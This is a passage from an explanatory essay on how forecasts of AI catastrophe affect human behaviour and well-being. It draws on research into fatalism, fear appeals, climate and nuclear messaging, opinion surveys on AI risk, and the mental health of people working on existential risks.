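This problem would be worse for AI. If the nurse in Leeds truthfully answered that she had little influence over the outcome, she would look like a fatalist, even though she knows she has some. Aktipis and Pepper (2025) study a more precise belief, perceived uncontrollable mortality risk, which is the risk of death that a person attributes to things outside her control. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% and no influence over AI companies would score high without being mistaken. A good questionnaire about AI would need separate questions about how likely a catastrophe is, whether any government or company could prevent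 it, and how much the respondent could contribute.

### Does optimism improve performance?

If fatalism discourages effort, optimism is an obvious remedy to consider. Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore tested how well it works in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015). In surveys, people recommended optimism mainly to someone carrying out a decision, and less to someone still making it. They also thought it helped most when the person's own actions had a large influence on the result. Both views are sensible, since optimism can't change a result that is left to chance.

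The researchers then tested whether optimism helps as much as people think. They led some participants to expect to do well on a task and others to expect to do badly, while other people predicted the results. The tasks included a mathematics test and a search for the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Optimistic participants searched for longer, but optimism improved performance much less than predicted.

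Searching for longer can help if a task rewards persistence. But a person who can't solve an equation won't necessarily solve it by spending another five minutes on it, and the same may be true of a researcher who keeps working on a method that can't make AI safe. Optimism could do more good over years than in a short experiment, because it may keep people in a difficult field long enough to learn it, but it could also do more harm by leading them to ignore signs for years that their plan isn't working.

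The experiment is therefore a reason not to exaggerate the chance of survival to motivate people. Exaggeration would probably help them less than expected, and they need an accurate estimate to choose what to work on.

### What carries over to AI

Kerwin thinks that rational fatalism could arise with any incurable condition that people either have or don't have and can't detect immediately. An AI catastrophe resembles this in some ways. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and it can't be reversed. It couldn't already have happened without our knowing, but someone might think that it is already too late to prevent. She would then see no point in further precautions, much as Daniel sees no point in using a condom.

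The largest difference is in how much one person can do. If Daniel thinks each exposure carries a 10% risk, he can expect using a condom once to lower his chance of infection by 6.6 percentage points. The nurse's lifetime of campaigning would lower the risk from AI by about three in a hundred million. If somebody persuaded her that p(doom) was 40% instead of 90%, her effect according to the logistic curve would be less than three times as large, and still tiny. The kind of good news that made the most frightened people in Malawi more careful would therefore give her hardly any extra reason to act. If it did motivate her, it would probably do so by making her feel part of an effort that might succeed.

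The COVID-19 studies are closer to the AI case because one person who stays at home has little effect on a pandemic. But staying at home also protects that person, whereas nobody can escape extinction through their own precautions. Support for public measures is therefore a better guide to the AI case than private precautions are. Wang (2024), in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, surveyed 460 people in China in June 2022 and 450 in December about the government's strict "zero-COVID" policy. People who thought infection and death were hard to avoid were more likely to support the policy, although Wang had expected them to favour relaxing the restrictions.

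The surveys can't show why, and the findings on support for a strict policy in China may not apply to other countries. One possible explanation is that people who feel unable to protect themselves want the government to do it for them. If this is also true of AI, someone who feels personally helpless might be more willing to vote for a treaty, though perhaps no more willing to campaign for one.

An AI catastrophe would also happen only once, possibly many years from now. In Malawi people could take an HIV test, and during the pandemic they could watch case numbers fall after a lockdown. People who work to prevent extinction never get such a clear result, so they would have to learn that they have some control from smaller successes, such as a safety test that companies adopt. Nobody knows whether such successes can keep people motivated for decades. The COVID-19 experiments each took a single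 sitting, and Kerwin followed people for four months at most.

None of these experiments changed people's expectations about AI. Field gave warnings about AI to randomly chosen people, but their opinions hardly changed, so he couldn't have learned much about how a change of opinion affects behaviour. A better test might be to tell AI engineers the true results of a survey of their colleagues, which would be higher than some expected and lower than others expected, and then record whether they attended a safety course over the following year.

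Kerwin's arithmetic may apply best to the companies, because each controls a considerable share of the danger. Suppose ten companies each plan to build a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If one company holds back, the total risk falls by 3.9 percentage points, from 65.1% to 61.3%. If each system instead has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, one company's restraint lowers the total risk by only 0.1 points, from 99.9% to 99.8%. So a company that looks only at its own effect has less reason to hold back alone when it thinks the systems are more dangerous. But the ten companies together have more reason to stop, because stopping would remove a risk of 99.9% instead of 65.1%.

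## Whether frightening warnings lead people to act or give up

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to demand a halt to AI development, so they warn that AI will kill everyone. Jonas thought a prophet of doom should have much the same motive. Such warnings fail if frightened people give up instead. Psychologists have tested frightening warnings since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. On average the warnings work a little and seldom do harm, but few of the experiments involved a danger that people can't escape by changing their own habits.

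### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into following its advice. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a well-known theory of why some fear appeals fail, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) describes two judgements that a reader makes in turn. The reader first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she loses interest. If it frightens her, she judges whether she can do anything effective about it.

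A sunbather who is afraid of skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it to control the danger. If she thinks it is too late for sunscreen, she will control her fear instead. She may avoid thinking about cancer, deny that it is serious, or decide that the people warning her are trying to manipulate her. Witte thinks the more people do to control their fear, the less they do about the danger.

In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act or avoid the subject. For illustration, suppose threat and efficacy each run from 0 to 10, and the response is as strong as the threat. The response is positive (action) if efficacy is greater than the threat and negative (avoidance) if it is smaller.

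| Perceived threat | Efficacy 0 | Efficacy 5 | Efficacy 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 | +6 |
| 9 | −9 | −9 | +9 |

People in the middle column become more active as the threat grows, until it exceeds their efficacy and they suddenly give up. Witte calls this the critical point. If she is right, a campaigner who has moved people to act by announcing a p(doom) of 20% could make them give up by announcing 60%.

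Daniel was nearly sure he already had HIV, so he saw no point in using a condom. Like Witte's frightened reader, he took less care because he saw more danger. But he had reasoned from the odds, so learning that the risk was lower could change his mind. Witte's reader needs a remedy she believes in, and with one she may start to act even if she still thinks the risk is just as high.

The model's weakness is that threat and efficacy have no common unit. Witte grants that people compare them subjectively. A defender of the model can therefore explain any failed warning by claiming that the threat exceeded efficacy, and any successful one by claiming that it didn't. To test the model, researchers have to vary both threat and efficacy.

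Forecasts of AI catastrophe raise a further difficulty because a p(doom) combines the size of the threat with the chance that people can avert it. A dermatologist can tell a patient her risk with and without sunscreen, but a single p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do. A reader who sees 99% learns both that the threat is enormous and that the forecaster expects every remedy to fail. Ruth could avoid this by publishing her separate figures with and without a slowdown, which are just as frightening but include something people can do.

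Witte suggests that people feel most threatened and least able to protect themselves when a danger is both dreadful and poorly understood, like a nuclear accident. Superintelligence is presumably another such danger. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll Witte cites, taken near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. The public debate about p(doom) gives people a lot of information about the risk of catastrophe but very little about how they would be protected.

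Witte counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear. That makes sense for a sunbather, whose anger can't reduce the danger from the sun, but protesters sometimes get reactors closed. When a danger comes from other people's decisions, anger may be a way of controlling the danger. The same applies to marches outside AI companies, so an experiment on warnings about AI would be wrong to classify anger as avoidance.

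People can also be too calm to respond. In 1988 the American government advised some 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but hardly anyone was interested, because people underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had little radon. A product manager who puts the risk from AI at 1% without checking is too calm in the same way. Telling him about promising safety research would be useless until he was worried.

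### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 separate samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. In each experiment, one group got a frightening message, and another got a milder message, a neutral one or none. The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who got the frightening message would score higher on these measures about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

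Messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they included an efficacy statement, which assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when they didn't. Efficacy statements therefore help, consistent with Witte's model, but warnings worked without them too. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired, and they reject the idea that warnings without efficacy statements do harm.

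This doesn't refute Witte, who thinks people fall back on their earlier beliefs when a message omits the remedy. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows he could stop smoking. Most people have no such beliefs about what they could do about AI, so a warning that doesn't mention a remedy could leave them feeling more helpless than a similar warning about tobacco would.

The comparison is also between different studies, which may have differed in other ways, so experiments that varied the efficacy statement themselves are better evidence. In one by Wong and Cappella, an anti-smoking message with little about efficacy had an effect of −0.01, and one with more had an effect of 0.81, with nearly 280 people in each comparison. But the pattern isn't reliable. When Wurtele and Maddux used fear to promote exercise, the message without any efficacy statement had an effect of 1.42,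 and adding only a statement that people were able to exercise reduced it to −0.11. Each of those comparisons had 40 people, so much of this difference may be chance.

Several of the other findings bear on how people warn about AI:

- Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05). There is thus no evidence here that a campaigner gains by exaggerating. But only 21 samples allowed this comparison, and the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a considerable loss from too much fear is still possible.
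- Messages worked better when they recommended doing something once (0.43) than when they recommended doing it repeatedly (0.21). Signing a petition is more like the first, and a career in AI safety is more like the second.
- Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour. A warning about extinction is as severe as a warning can be, but if it gives no date, people may not feel that it concerns them.
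- Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem had an average effect of −0.11. The interval runs from −0.41 to 0.18, so this isn't good evidence of a backfire. It is still a reason for caution in telling proud engineers that their life's work will kill everyone.

An average can also hide a minority who give up. If a warning moved 90% of readers by 0.35 standard deviations in the right direction and the other 10% by 0.25 in the wrong direction, the average would still be 0.29. In Malawi, about a tenth of participants behaved like fatalists, and an average over everyone would have hidden them.

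### Does it matter whether the remedy works?

An efficacy statement can be about whether the remedy works or whether the reader can carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted the two together, but Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated them in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. They used 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, many of them from the same studies, and excluded attitudes, counting only intentions and behaviour.

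Fear appeals had a larger effect when they told people that the recommended action works (0.35, compared with 0.18 when they didn't). Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no difference (0.29 with this message and 0.31 without it).

That is encouraging for anyone campaigning for a treaty. Campaigners can't credibly tell a voter that she could negotiate one herself, but they can explain how governments could detect secret training of AI systems. She might respond to a good explanation if what matters is whether the remedy would work. However, people may have ignored reassurance about their own abilities because the experiments mostly recommended things they already knew they could do, such as using a condom. Stopping a technology that several governments want is much harder, so doubts about one's ability could matter more there.

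Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at messages that cast doubt on the remedy, for example by pointing out that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. These messages had a positive effect of 0.23. If doubt made frightened people give up, the effect should have been negative. This result is the best evidence in the review against the fear that discouraging warnings backfire, but the doubt was fairly mild. The messages didn't tell participants that they would die whatever they did, and someone who learns that condoms sometimes fail still has an excellent reason to use one.

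Messages that told people the action would be difficult had an effect of only 0.09, and the interval included zero. With just 575 participants, this result is too uncertain to show much, but it is a little worrying for campaigns about AI, because an honest campaigner has to admit that a worldwide halt would be difficult.

### Intentions are easier to change than behaviour

Most of these experiments measured what people thought or intended soon after reading a message. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and greater efficacy helped only when threat was high (by 0.71). Peters and his co-authors conclude that nobody should use threatening messages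 until a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

The result from Peters and his co-authors is closer to Witte's model than that of Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found some effect even without efficacy statements. Both results could be right if fear alone can change opinions but people need a remedy before they will change what they do. Six studies aren't enough to settle this, and Peters and his co-authors included so few partly because they thought most of the other research was badly designed.

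Research on vaccination has the same gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes and intentions and made them more likely to look for information. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a frightening message, and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

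The participants in this research were also unusual targets for a political campaign. In the samples Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, participants were 23 on average and two-thirds were women, on whom fear appeals work slightly better. Four-fifths of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. Their eleven comparisons on environmental subjects had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer, though Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for messages about the environment and society. One likely reason for the gap between cancer and the environment is that a cancer test protects the person who has it, while cycling to work does almost nothing to protect the cyclist from climate change. If so, warnings about AI should have effects closer to those of environmental messages.

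### Climate change

The largest experiment on climate messages supports this. Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. The team measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that paid for trees to be planted.

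The gloomy message increased information sharing by about 12%, the most of the eleven interventions. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the eleven increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

Sharing a post takes a few seconds, while the tree-planting task took patience, and people share alarming things for many reasons. If AI is similar, a frightening interview could reach millions of people without getting any of them to do much. The drop in tree planting doesn't show that the messages made people despair, because participants who had just spent several minutes on a reading or writing exercise may have been tired of the survey.

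Hopeful messages can also make people less willing to act. In Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding's 2016 study, "A cautionary note about messages of hope", people who read an optimistic account of progress in cutting carbon emissions became less motivated to help, apparently because the problem felt less urgent. Hayes and Clerk's hopeful essay about COVID-19, by contrast, raised support for precautions. Hornsey and Fielding's participants read that things were already improving, while Hayes and Clerk's read that people could do something that would work. For AI, news that the companies have become more careful offers the first kind of hope, and evidence that an inspection regime could catch cheats offers the second. Campaigners who want people to act should prefer the second kind, but they shouldn't hide the first if it is true.

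Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith analysed survey answers from several countries and found that people who believed climate change was unstoppable were less willing to pay or change their behaviour to reduce it. Fatalism may have discouraged them, but someone who doesn't want to pay higher fuel taxes also has a motive to decide that the taxes would be useless. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the fatalism or the unwillingness came first.

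### Nuclear war and the end of the world

In one respect, nuclear war is a better parallel to AI than climate change is, because it could kill most people suddenly. Millions of people protested against nuclear weapons during the 1980s, but many more worried and did nothing. The psychologist Susan Fiske, who reviewed the research in 1987, found that activists differed from everyone else partly in believing that they could influence politics. In 1983, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared anti-nuclear activists with survivalists, who prepared to live through a war, and found that the two groups differed in whether they thought people could prevent one.

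Fear can lead people to act without lowering the risk, as the survivalists show. A millionaire who builds a bunker in New Zealand because he is afraid of AI has done nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and the bunker probably wouldn't save him from a superintelligence.

Activism may build people's confidence that action works, as well as result from it. A woman who joins a march because her sister asked her to might come home convinced that protest works, and Bandura's research suggests that such experience is the best source of confidence. If activism does build confidence, an AI campaign might do better to ask people for something small and concrete than to argue with them about whether action is possible.

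Some people expect the end of the world without fearing it. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed people in North America about how soon the end will come, whether humans or God will cause it, whether they themselves can influence it, and whether it will be a good thing. The researchers treat these as separate beliefs. In the surveys, people who expected humans to cause the end were generally more willing to support drastic measures against global dangers than those who attributed it to God.

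Belief in approaching doom can therefore affect conduct in different ways. Someone who expects God to end the world and save the faithful has little reason to support regulating data centres. AI forecasters say that people are creating the danger, and this evidence suggests that believing so should encourage action. An engineer who believes that superintelligence is inevitable and will be a worthy successor to humanity is more like the religious believer, even if he is an atheist.

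### Warnings about AI

In Field's experiment, a short written warning barely changed the opinions of participants with a background in machine learning. A live event for the public had more effect. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

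The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to change their answer.

| How much people had already heard | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
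|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

There was no control group, so we can't be sure how much of the change was due to Soares's arguments. The event probably caused most of it, since people don't often revise their view of human extinction in an hour without a reason, but some may have wanted to please the speaker or fit in with the rest of the audience. The audience had also chosen to come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced.

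The share of people who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% before the talk to 85% after it, so the talk didn't make people say the problem was no longer worth bothering with. But someone who has given up on governments could still agree that it should be a priority. The survey had no question about whether people thought a catastrophe could be prevented, and nobody recorded whether they acted afterwards.

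A larger survey comes closer to measuring willingness to act. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 American adults in the summer of 2023. To measure perceived risk, the survey asked people, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. It also asked about slowing AI development and banning systems such as artificial general intelligence smarter than humans.

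People who saw more risk from AI were much more likely to support both a slowdown and a ban. After adjusting for demographics and for trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself, each standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for a ban. If most alarmed people had given up on doing anything about AI, the relationship should have been much weaker or negative.

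Only one of the four questions about risk concerned extinction, and people agreed with it less than with the others (3.9 on average, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations). The result may therefore come more from worries about jobs or privacy than from fear of extinction. It is also only a correlation. For example, a writer who dislikes AI because it imitates her work may want to ban it for that reason, and also be more willing to believe that it is dangerous.

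The survey also bears on efficacy. Its measure of trust in government included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is close to asking whether regulation could work. After controlling for the other factors, people with higher trust scores were somewhat more likely to support a slowdown or a ban. Witte's model predicts more specifically that alarm should increase support among people who think governments can control AI, and increase it much less, or even reduce it, among people who think they can't. Bullock and colleagues didn't test this, because they estimated the effects of risk and trust separately and then added them. Another researcher could test it with their data, which are public.

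### What polls can't show

Polls show that many people are worried. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The following year, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. In a Politico poll in autumn 2026, 63% of respondents reportedly saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% favoured pausing its development.

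The gap between the 63% who are alarmed and the 48% who want a pause doesn't show that 15% of people are alarmed but have given up, because the same totals could hide very different levels of support among the alarmed. At one extreme, everyone who wants a pause could be alarmed, in which case 76% of the alarmed would want one. At the other, all of the calm could want a pause, perhaps to protect their jobs, along with only 17% of the alarmed, which would mean that alarm strongly discourages people from supporting a pause. Pollsters can settle this by publishing the answers of the alarmed and the calm separately. The survey by Bullock and colleagues, which connected the two questions, makes the second extreme very unlikely.

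Polls about a pause in AI development measure only what people support. Telling a pollster that you favour a pause takes little effort, and somebody who has lost all hope of one may still say yes. Inaction doesn't prove that people have given up either, because they may be busy or waiting for somebody to ask them.

A campaign could test this directly by randomly dividing its mailing list into four groups. Each group would receive either a moderate or a very high estimate of the danger, with or without an explanation of how a treaty would work, and the campaign would count how many people in each group wrote to their representatives. Few people would write, so the experiment would need a large mailing list. If 2% of people write after one message and 2.5% after another, the campaign would need to send each message to about 14,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A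 campaign with a smaller list could easily conclude that the wording made no difference, even though one message had persuaded 25% more people to write.

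## The well-being of people who work on catastrophic risks

People who work on AI risk for a living have to think about catastrophe every day, and those who think it is likely expect to fail. Some of them say that a person can take a bleak forecast seriously, work on the problem and still live well.

The weakest claim is that some people who work on catastrophic risks stay happy, which a few honest examples would establish. A stronger claim is that people in the field typically stay happy, and testing that would take a representative survey. The strongest is that the work itself makes them happier than they would be if they believed the same forecast and did nothing. Researchers could test that only by comparing people who were alike apart from what they did about the danger. There is good evidence for the weakest claim but much less for the other two.

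### What therapists hear

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that she had never seen an existential threat like AI in her career. According to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, even clients who don't work in technology talk to her about it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compared the mood to depression over climate change, in which people sense that something is deeply wrong but feel that acting would be futile, so the depression becomes diffuse.

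Rachel Wood, a therapist who teaches colleagues about the psychological effects of technology, asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether their clients raised existential worries about AI. About half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*. A therapist with only one such client could say yes, so the share of clients who raise these worries may be much smaller. If each therapist has 40 clients and slightly fewer than one client in fifty mentions the subject, about half of the therapists will have heard about it.

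Most "AI anxiety" also has little to do with extinction. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, told The Washington Post that most distress about AI concerns more immediate problems, according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial y por qué preocupa a los expertos* (2026). The most common fear is losing one's job. In a 2026 Pew survey that Infobae cites, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. That group would include an accountant who expects software to replace her but sees no chance of an AI catastrophe.

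Forecasts of doom seem to hurt some people who are already vulnerable. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a mother of three in New Hampshire who thought about AI almost constantly for days after reading the latest apocalyptic predictions and learning that people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder and becomes convinced that she will be safe from a danger if she keeps thinking about it. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are outside her control. The same advice would be bad for a senior engineer at an AI company, who does have some control.

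### Distress among people who work on the risks

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. He discussed it in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's biggest problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, and were mostly aged 25 to 45.

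| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. But the median respondent reported six problems, 52% said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

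People who are struggling are probably more likely to finish a survey about struggling. If people with burnout were three times as likely as others to answer, a true rate of 32% would show up as 59%. The survey also missed everyone who had burned out and left, which biases the figures downward. Because Greenberg's respondents included people who work on farm animals, the results for people who work on AI alone could be better or worse.

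The table gives some reason to doubt that the prospect of extinction is the main cause of the distress. Hopelessness and fear of death come at the bottom, while the problems at the top are common among ambitious young people in insecure jobs. In a survey of more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers published in *Nature* in 2020, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships that last only a few months, and then have to apply for another fellowship, a grant or a job. This insecurity might make them sleep badly even if their work had nothing to do with catastrophic risks.

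The stakes probably make these ordinary problems worse. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said that people in the field can feel that any time they spend on board games or holidays is taken from preventing extinction. Therapists who treat such people told her that many live in a constant low-grade emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, written by a psychotherapist, also describes patterns highly specific to this group, of which gloom about the future is only one. But therapists mostly see people who need therapy, so their clients may not be typical of the field. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, an office that many AI safety organisations share, but this is one resident's impression of one summer.

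First-person accounts differ widely. In a reply to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a man of 35 describes having panic attacks for months after illness and AI news together convinced him that he would die soon. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, needed about a decade to get over learning about the risk and failing to meet some demanding moral standards, but is now happier and more productive. Another has worked 50 to 70 hours a week for years without feeling especially gloomy, and expects he would work about as hard if he thought AGI was 15 years further away. Rodriguez remembers a high when she first became convinced that the risks were real. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, and the ideas were as interesting as a good science fiction novel.

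These people chose to discuss their feelings in public, so we can't use their accounts to estimate how common each experience is. The accounts do show that some people believe the forecasts, work hard and live well. We don't know whether this is typical, and Greenberg's results suggest that most people in the field find it hard at least some of the time.

### Does acting on a danger make people feel better?

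Rodriguez (2026) reports that some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began concrete work. The work may have been the cause, but people often start a new job when their mood is already improving, and those who became more anxious because of the work may have quit.

Research on climate change is more systematic. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in "Climate change anxiety and mental health", surveyed 284 American students aged 18 to 35. They asked about symptoms of depression and about distress over climate change, such as whether thinking about it disturbed the students' sleep or concentration. The link between this distress and depression was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with a group. Individual action, such as recycling, made no significant difference to the link.

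If collective action protects people, it may do so by giving them friends or by making them feel that the group can succeed. Both would apply to collective action on AI. But the students answered only once, and depression makes people less likely to attend meetings. Some worried students may have stopped campaigning because they were depressed, which would make campaigning look protective even if it had no effect.

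In "Some benefits of being an activist" (2009), Malte Klar and Tim Kasser used an experiment to test whether activism improves well-being. They had students write to the management of their college cafeteria, some about ethical matters, such as where the food came from, and others about how it tasted. Those who wrote about ethics felt more alive and energetic afterwards. The activism itself seems to have caused this, but the effect of writing one letter is weak evidence of how a ten-year career spent trying to prevent extinction affects people.

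Long campaigns can wear people out. For his 2019 paper "Fighting racism, battling burnout", the education researcher Paul Gorski interviewed 30 American racial justice activists who had burned out. The activists blamed the emotional strain of the cause and hostility from opponents, as well as how activists treated each other. Gorski chose people who had burned out, so his study can't show how common burnout is. But it suggests that a movement can reduce burnout without achieving its goals, since colleagues can share credit and stop attacking one another even while the forecast stays bleak.

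Burnout may also depend on whether work seems to produce results. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* says he burns out when the connection between effort, results and natural rewards breaks, and thinks long hours alone don't cause it. This is only one person's theory, but it fits the research on learned helplessness, in which animals that had been unable to stop electric shocks later gave up trying to escape them. AI safety is hard in this respect because people trying to prevent extinction rarely find out whether they made a difference.

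### When it helps to give up

In 2003, the psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues published three studies of how people respond to goals they can't reach. The participants were students, adults of different ages, and parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who found it easier to let go of unattainable goals and take up new ones tended to report greater well-being. In a 2007 study, Gregory Miller and Wrosch followed 90 adolescents for a year. Those who had trouble giving up on goals showed rising levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation.

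Even if preventing an AI catastrophe is an unattainable goal, these findings seem to be only a weak reason to abandon it, because the benefits are modest. In a 2020 review of 31 samples, Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath found that quality of life had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the ability to let go of goals and about 0.2 with the ability to find new ones. In the usual questionnaire, people report how they generally react when they have to stop pursuing something important. Their answers don't establish whether a particular goal was unattainable, or whether giving it up made anyone happier. Depression could also make it harder to let go and to find something new.

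A goal with a 5% chance of success is still attainable. Well-being also isn't the only thing that matters. A lifeguard who decides that a distant swimmer is beyond help may feel calmer straight away, but that is no reason to stop swimming towards him if she could still reach him.

Wrosch's research is more useful for deciding which goals to drop. The parents of a child with cancer may have to give up a promotion or a holiday without giving up on the child. Suppose Tomas has spent four years on a way of detecting deception in AI systems and no longer thinks it will work. He can abandon the method and join a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, while still wanting the same outcome. Dropping the goal of being the person who saves the world would also help him, since almost nobody will achieve it even if the world is saved.

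Leaving the field makes the most sense for someone whose work is making her ill, who would be easy to replace, and who has something else she wants to do. The case for leaving is weaker for someone with rare skills or influence, though she too may have to leave if she becomes too exhausted to use them. Since her misery may come from the job rather than the forecast, she could try a new manager or a different team first.

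### Moods that don't track the state of the world

Nate Soares, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, has long advised people not to be grim about the state of the world. He imagines that each person has an internal "grim-o-meter", which many people try to match to how bad things are. When they hear of an earthquake, they think they ought to feel grimmer, and may feel guilty if they don't.

Soares thinks it is a mistake for people to let their mood track the danger to humanity, because a mood has too few settings to represent a world of billions of people. He puts the number at about seven, or twelve at best. A mood that tracked the danger would stay at its grimmest until the danger passed. If people adjusted it to move more, it would swing in response to distant events that have nothing to do with what they need to do today. He recommends that mood follow the task at hand, so that a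 person becomes grim when her work is hard and relaxes when she has a chance to rest. She could then enjoy a picnic while fully aware that the world is in trouble.

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% can enjoy a picnic without being dishonest, because her forecast hasn't changed. She would be deceiving herself only if her good mood led her to lower that estimate to 5%, or to neglect something she had promised to do about the risk.

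In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruben Bloom separates four questions that a frightened person tends to answer all at once: what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to, and what to feel. He wants his beliefs to be true, however unpleasant. When deciding what to do, he tries to get as much value as he can, both now and in the future. He compares this to a man who loved foreign food but couldn't afford to travel, and so ate at foreign restaurants in his own city.

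Bloom refuses to deliberately distract himself from the danger of AI catastrophe, because he thinks someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is hardly better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. He expects to think about the danger too much, which will hurt him a little, because most people think about it far too little. This may suit him, but his extra worrying doesn't make up for other people's indifference unless it leads him to do something useful.

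*A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes how its author spends most of the time in a "Slow World", where there is always another day, and can bear only minutes or hours in a "Fast World" that has less than ten years left. The author calls this a form of denial, which seems too harsh. Someone who has taken the forecast into account in deciding about her pension, her vote and her job gains nothing by thinking about it again while she does the washing-up.

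Bloom advises making room for feelings. He thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that fighting it makes it worse. He allows himself to change a painful feeling by correcting a false belief or improving the situation, but not by believing something false or distracting himself in a way that makes him worse at dealing with the problem. While he waits, he enjoys good meals and time with his daughter, because people can feel dread and pleasure at the same time.

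### Therapy for a fear that may be justified

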